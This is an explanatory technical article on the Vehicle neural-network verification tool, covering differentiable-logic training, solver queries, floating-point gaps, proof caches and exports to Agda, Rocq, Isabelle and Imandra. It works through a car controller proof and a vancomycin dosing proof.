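In ordinary logic, "A and A" means the same as A. Of these three, only the Gödel logic preserves this, so under the other two a user can change the loss by repeating a condition. But the Gödel `and` depends only on the worse of its two parts, so training gets no signal from the other part until the two are equal, whereas with addition both parts always contribute.

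Daggitt and colleagues listed five logics in 2025: DL2, Gödel, product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. The current manual's training chapter names only DL2 and one called Vehicle, and is inconsistent about which is the default, so it is safer to specify one. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* explains how users can also define their own logic. Its example seems to swap the rules for `==` and `!=`, so anyone who copied it unchanged would get a loss for `x == y` that drives x and y apart when minimised.

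### Sampling the quantified variables

The car's `forall` covers infinitely many pairs of readings, but a loss function can evaluate only some of them. The compiler separates the conditions on the readings from the condition on the network's output. The requirement that both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre defines the region to sample. The differentiable logic translates only the condition on the output into a loss.

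According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, the default sampler takes 10 points and moves each one 5 times in the direction that increases the loss, using only the sign of the gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with each reading). For the car, if the network's output stayed the same, the points that break the upper bound would move towards a current reading of 3.25 and a previous reading of −3.25. There 2·current − previous is 9.75, so the controller must output a value between −11 and −8.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at the points the sampler found. Adversarial training, a standard method for robustness, also searches for bad inputs and then corrects the weights. Vehicle applies these two steps to whatever property the user has written.

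In practice, the network must also perform its ordinary task, so the training code adds the property's loss to the usual one. Vehicle's tutorial weights the two equally. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023) reports that differentiable logics introduce a setting, presumably the relative weight of the two losses, that is hard to tune and strongly affects how well the logics work.

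Daggitt also plans to use the loss to search quickly for counterexamples, by keeping the network fixed and changing the readings to make the loss as large as possible. In June 2026 this search was still "soon to be implemented". It could save a long solver run when a property is clearly false, but failing to find a counterexample would not prove that the property holds.

### Which logic works best?

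Until recently, the logics were hard to compare. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues attributed this to the variety of the logics and the uneven rigour of their definitions, and proposed a common language for defining them. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) develops the formal treatment further in Rocq and includes soundness results for the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and DL2 logics, among others.

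*Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and Komendantskaya, 2026) presents the choice of logic as a trade-off between logical laws and behaviour in training. Fuzzy logics such as Gödel's have well-understood laws, while DL2 was designed for deep learning. The paper proposes Quantitative Linear Logic, which satisfies most of the standard laws of linear logic, a logic that keeps track of how often a proof uses each assumption. It also tests whether networks that withstand attacks, which are searches for inputs that break the property, also pass a solver's check. The two results correlate well for Quantitative Linear Logic, and the paper says this sets it apart from the best existing methods. If that holds up elsewhere, attacks could show when a network is ready for a solver run, since they take much less computation. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative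 Linear Logic* (2026) works out how minimising the loss relates to satisfying the specification, and shows that a user can write a version of the logic in Vehicle itself.

No differentiable logic guarantees that the trained network has the property. The loss can be zero at all ten sampled points while the property fails somewhere between them, or training may stop before the loss reaches zero. Daggitt and colleagues call a guarantee after training an open problem. Cordeiro and colleagues describe differentiable logic as the weakest form of property-based training. Other methods, such as certified training, offer stronger guarantees, but usually for a limited range of properties.

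### What has been proved about the two translations?

Daggitt and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had proved both translations sound in Agda, and that the loss and the queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense". The 2026 query paper, by three of the same people, leaves a full formal proof to future work. These statements are compatible because the 2025 paper cites Agda code from 2024, before VNN-LIB had a formal semantics, so its proofs cannot cover the translation into VNN-LIB 2.0. The 2025 paper also does not say whether its proofs include the removal of problem-space variables, which the 2023 proof left out.

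Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey argue informally that the revised algorithm is correct. Nearly every step rewrites one part of the formula and can be checked separately. The exception is the equation x = e, which the algorithm moves away from the network application that produced it. This is safe because x is a new variable, so the equation restricts nothing else. A formal proof would need precise semantics for both Vehicle specifications and VNN-LIB queries, and would have to show that compilation preserves meaning. Roy and colleagues have defined the VNN-LIB semantics in Agda, and VNNLIB (2026) released the code in April. Their definition takes the meaning of the ONNX network file as given, because ONNX has no formal semantics.

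On the training side, the equivalence can only apply to an idealised loss that accounts for every possible reading, since ten sampled points can miss a counterexample. It is also unclear what exactly should be proved. In the June 2026 talk, Daggitt still listed as open questions what soundness should mean for differentiable logics and how these logics should treat quantifiers.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

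Vehicle and many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision and rounds the result of each operation. Although the car's bounds are exact in binary (0.09375 is 3/32), the network's sums are not, so a network that barely meets the 1.25 limit in exact arithmetic could violate it when run.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, guarantees from real-valued solvers do not carry over to floating-point implementations. They cite an algorithm by Jia and Rinard that finds floating-point counterexamples to properties a solver had verified. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that an analysis cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Solvers can also report counterexamples that do not exist in the running network.

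VNN-LIB 2.0 makes the assumption explicit by having a query declare its numbers as `float32`, a common floating-point type, or as `real`. Choosing `real` allows the solver to ignore rounding, and the person who writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the running network. Roy and colleagues included this option because excluding all solvers that work with real numbers seemed equally undesirable. Even a solver that modelled rounding exactly would need the order in which the computer adds the numbers, because the order can change the result, and ONNX files do not record that order.

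## How do verified network properties enter a larger proof, and what has been proved that way?

In the car example, the solver checks only the controller. To show that the car stays on the road, someone must also prove that any controller meeting the condition keeps the car safe (the system lemma) and combine that proof with the solver's result. Vehicle helps by translating the specification into a file that a theorem prover can import.

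### The Agda file for the car

The command `vehicle verify` runs the solver and saves the result, and `vehicle export` then writes the file. For the car, the lines that matter in Agda are these, slightly shortened:

```
postulate controller : Input → Output

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkSpecification record { cache = "controller-result" }
```

`postulate` makes Agda assume that a function of this type exists. Agda never receives the network's weights, so a proof can mention the controller but cannot calculate its output. The type of `safe` is the property: for every x, if the readings are in range, the output meets the condition. After the equals sign, where a person would normally write a proof, `checkSpecification` is a macro that calls Vehicle while Agda checks the file. Agda accepts `safe` if Vehicle reports that the solver verified the property. `abstract`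 hides this mechanism from later proofs, which can use only the statement.

The solver worked with scaled numbers, but the exported property is in metres, as in the specification, so the linking lemma never appears in Agda. According to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, a user who exports without a saved result also gets the property as a postulate, and Agda then accepts it without checking.

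### The proof cache

Agda users may recheck a file several times a minute. Marabou needed about 20 seconds for the car's two queries in 2022, so running it at every check would make Agda unpleasant to use. The macro instead reads the proof cache, which holds the solver's results and the location and hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of each network and dataset file. If someone retrains the network, its hash no longer matches the stored one, and the check fails until the user runs the solver on the new file.

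This protection is incomplete because Agda runs the macro only when it first checks the generated file or when that file changes, so it can miss a network replaced within a single session. Daggitt and colleagues described another problem in 2022: someone could edit the exported statement, for example by changing 1.25 to 0.5, and Vehicle would not detect the change. Vehicle stored a hash of the Agda file, but an Agda macro could not identify the file that had called it, so Vehicle could not compare that file with the hash.

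### Why the car never leaves the road

The Agda model describes the car with four numbers, all zero at the start: wind speed w, position p, sideways velocity v and latest sensor reading s. At each step, the wind speed changes, the position changes by v plus the new wind speed, the sensor reads the new position, and the controller's output changes v. The theorem covers lists of any length in which every wind change is within the limit of 1 and every sensor error is within the limit of 0.25.

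Daggitt and colleagues prove it by induction and leave the details to their accompanying code, but the definitions are enough to work out a proof. The quantity to watch is p + v + w, the position the car would reach at the next step if the wind speed stayed the same. Three facts hold after every step:

- p + v + w is between −2 and 2.
- p is between −3 and 3.
- s is within 0.25 of p.

They hold at the start because everything is zero. Suppose they hold at one step, and let p′, v′, w′ and s′ be the values at the next. The new position p′ is p + v + w plus the change in wind speed, so its distance from the centre is less than 2 + 1 = 3, and the car is still on the road. The sensor's accuracy gives the third fact. Both readings are then within 3.25 of the centre, so the controller's condition applies.

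That leaves the first fact. Since v + w′ = p′ − p, and v′ is v plus the controller's output,

p′ + v′ + w′ = output + 2p′ − p

The condition keeps output + 2s′ − s between −1.25 and 1.25. Replacing the sensor readings with the true positions changes this value by at most 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. So p′ + v′ + w′ is between −2 and 2, and the same argument applies to the next step.

The bounds leave no slack, because 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 is exactly 3, half the width of the road. The proof does not depend on the network's size or structure, so it would be the same for a controller with 20 nodes as for the one with 20,000.

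### Comparison with reachability tools

Reachability tools such as CORA follow the whole system for a fixed number of steps, and Daggitt and colleagues put the usual limit at a few hundred. They cite a 2025 study of a gliding drone by Kessler, Komendantskaya and others to show how quickly these tools slow down. In the car example, the wind speed can be as high as n after n steps, and the velocity has to cancel it, so the ranges of both keep growing. A reachability tool that tracked each separately would miss that the sum of position, velocity and wind speed stays small.

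But a person had to find that sum and the condition on the controller. Reachability tools need neither, which is their main attraction. There is also no direct comparison on the benchmarks used in competitions between these tools. Daggitt and colleagues did not attempt those benchmarks because the benchmarks require non-linear specifications, and the existing non-linear solvers do not yet support VNN-LIB 2.0.

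Vehicle's developers know of only one earlier attempt at a split proof, in which Teuber and colleagues combined the theorem prover KeYmaera X with a solver called NCubeV. The guarantees from that work also cover all future time, but Teuber and colleagues joined the two halves of the proof with a pen-and-paper argument.

### Booleans and propositions

Vehicle has one type, `Bool`, for everything that is true or false, whereas Agda and Rocq distinguish Booleans from propositions. A Boolean is a value that the prover can compute, such as whether 3 ≤ 5. A proposition is a statement that needs a proof, such as the claim that the controller is safe for all readings. Agda cannot compute whether that claim is true because it has neither the network nor a solver. Vehicle's designers did not want to burden machine-learning engineers with this distinction, so the compiler has to work out whether each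 expression should be a Boolean or a proposition.

The difficulty is that one function may need to be both. Suppose a specification defines `neg b = not b` and uses it twice, where `f` is a network:

- `calc x` is defined as `if neg (x <= 0) then 0 else 1`.
- The property is `neg (forall x . calc x <= f x)`.

The condition of an `if` must be a Boolean, because Agda has to compute which branch to take. The `forall` statement must be a proposition. Daggitt and colleagues handle this with the same reusable type checker that finds non-linear expressions:

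1. The compiler replaces each Boolean operation with an overloaded one that has a Boolean version and a proposition version.
2. The definition of `neg` gives no reason to prefer either, so the choice becomes a hidden parameter of the function.
3. In `calc`, the `if` settles the parameter as Boolean. In the property, the `forall` settles it as a proposition.
4. Monomorphisation then makes a separate copy for each use, `negBool` and `negProp`.

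The compiler can generate code for any of the provers from the resulting intermediate language. A `forall` inside the condition of an `if` makes the two requirements conflict, and the compiler should report an error. The solver backend accepts some of these specifications, so a user could apparently verify a property and then be unable to export it.

The paper's soundness theorem concerns this pass. If a specification is well typed and the pass succeeds, the result is also well typed and differs only in its Boolean expressions, each of which becomes one or more expressions with the same meaning. The theorem assumes that the Haskell code for type checking, constraint solving and monomorphisation is correct. Its proof is a paragraph of ordinary argument, with no computer check, and it stops at the intermediate language, before the compiler writes any Agda or Rocq. (In the printed definitions,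 the Boolean version of `=>` is plain `or`. This looks like a slip, since "a implies b" means "not a, or b".)

### Four theorem provers

Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem about the car in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Supporting a new prover requires a library of definitions in that prover, mainly for tensors, and some Haskell in the compiler to generate code for it.

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
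|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library already available | no | no | yes | no |
| Lines in tensor library | 192 | 939 | 783 | 1,055 |
| Other lines in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Lines of Haskell in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Uses the proof cache | yes | yes | no | no |

The paper gives an average of 775 lines of prover code, but these four totals average about 1,064 lines, or about 868 without Isabelle's existing tensor library. Either way, supporting a new prover takes far less code than the training and solver backends, which take up 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python.

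Vehicle's developers targeted Agda first because they knew it well, although it suits this work least. Agda's standard library has no agreed version of the real numbers, so Vehicle exports reals as rationals. This is sound for a network that only adds, multiplies and compares, because those operations never produce an irrational number from rational ones. It fails for a network that uses a function like tanh, whose values are generally irrational.

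In Rocq, Vehicle builds on MathComp, a large library of formal mathematics that includes real analysis. MathComp had no tensors, so the project wrote a general library that represents them as matrices, and MathComp has since adopted it. Vehicle's manual says an exported property is an axiom by default. With the cache, it becomes a lemma that Rocq checks by calling Vehicle.

Types in Isabelle/HOL cannot depend on values, so its ordinary tensor type does not record a shape. Vehicle therefore generates a special type for a given shape, such as tensors of exactly two numbers. It places the network and its property in a locale, a named set of assumptions that a proof can choose to work under. This is tidier than a global axiom because it keeps the unproved assumption visible and separate. Without the proof cache, though, users have to notice for themselves when the network has changed.

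Imandra is a commercial system in which every statement is an executable Boolean function, so the split between Booleans and propositions causes little trouble there. An Imandra notebook had already proved that the car with the original 1990 controller, which has no neural network, never strays more than 3 units from the axis. However, Imandra's standard libraries lack exponentials, logarithms and derivatives, and the project's next example needed all three.

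### A controller for drug doses

In this study, a network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, and the aim is to prove that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a safe limit. The network receives the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 nodes, and Daggitt and colleagues trained it on simulated data with Vehicle's loss function.

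They use a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume of blood, V. A dose D enters the blood at a rate set by ka and leaves it at a rate set by ke. After time t, its contribution to the concentration is

C(D, t) = D·ka / (V·(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))

This rises to a peak at t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke), then falls towards zero. At the peak, ka·e^(−ka·t*) equals ke·e^(−ke·t*), so the height simplifies to (D/V)·e^(−ke·t*). For the rates in the paper's example command, ka = 3.5 and ke = 4.5, the peak comes after about 0.25 time units and its height is about 0.32·D/V.

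The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far. The proof requires the interval between doses to be at least t*, so that every earlier dose has already peaked when the next one arrives. From then on, the old doses together contribute no more than the current concentration c, and the new dose adds at most its own peak. The network therefore has to satisfy

c + (peak of the dose it chooses) ≤ limit

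for every c from 0 to the limit and for all permitted values of the other four inputs. If it does, the concentration stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies again. With a volume of 10, a limit of 30 and a current concentration of 20, the largest permitted dose is about 310.

The Rocq proof runs to about 1,200 lines. It uses MathComp's theory of derivatives to find the peak and CoqInterval to bound the exponentials, which Vehicle can handle only as decimal approximations. The paper's main theorem begins "For any neural network N", but the version with the proof makes explicit that it holds only for networks that meet the condition above. The Rocq argument works for any distinct positive rates, while Marabou's result covers only the values given in the command. The condition guards only against overdoses, so a network that never gave any drug would meet it.

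The exported Rocq file swaps the two rates given in the printed command, so that ka = 4.5 and ke = 3.5. This raises the peak to about 0.41·D/V and lowers the largest dose in the example to about 241. The error is probably in the command, since the other constants in the file agree with the file's rates.

Another mismatch is smaller but harder to dismiss. Because Marabou has trouble with strict inequalities, the exported file replaces the condition with a simpler requirement that the dose be below 0.001 when c is within 1% of the limit. The file also requires every dose to be above zero. At c = 30 exactly, any such dose takes the total over 30, by at most about 0.00004. An excess that small would not hurt a patient, but these printed axioms cannot establish the condition that the theorem needs.

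Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all future time. People who develop Vehicle wrote both this proof and the one about the car.

### Relying on Vehicle and the solver

Neither Agda nor Rocq checks the solver's reasoning. If Marabou wrongly reported that the controller meets its condition, or if Vehicle gave it the wrong queries, Agda would still accept a proof that the car stays on the road. This is the main objection to the approach, since people use theorem provers largely to avoid relying on big, complicated programs.

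Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle adds to what users must trust, but argue that the alternative, putting the trained network inside the prover, is impractical. Earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra all had trouble scaling, and they supported three kinds of operation, whereas PyTorch has about 3,500. They also think the risk of a mismatch in meaning between Vehicle and the prover is low, partly because Vehicle is a small language.

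An error in the paper's appendix gives reason for more caution. In the printed Rocq file for the car, the scaling function is missing a pair of brackets, so it computes x + 4/8 instead of (x + 4)/8. A reading of −3.25 metres becomes −2.75 instead of 0.09375, so the axiom in the file is not the property that the solver checked. The Agda version has the brackets. The car's proof would not expose the error, because it treats the scaling and the controller as one function and uses only the fact that this function meets the condition. The mistake may exist only in the printed listing, but neither the solver nor the prover would catch an error of this kind.

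It would be better for the solver to produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a theorem prover can check step by step. In 2022, Isac and colleagues published a method for making neural network solvers produce such certificates. In 2025, Desmartin and colleagues presented a certificate checker that is verified in Imandra and can import proofs from Marabou. Daggitt and colleagues were exploring that year whether certificates could replace the hashes, but connecting them to Vehicle was still future work in 2026.

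Isabelle's locales offer one way to make the connection. A user could replace the assumed network with a concrete one and the assumed property with a checked proof. But Isabelle would then need a representation of the network, whose size would again be a problem. A certificate also shows only that the solver answered its query correctly, so users would still depend on Vehicle to turn the specification into the right query.
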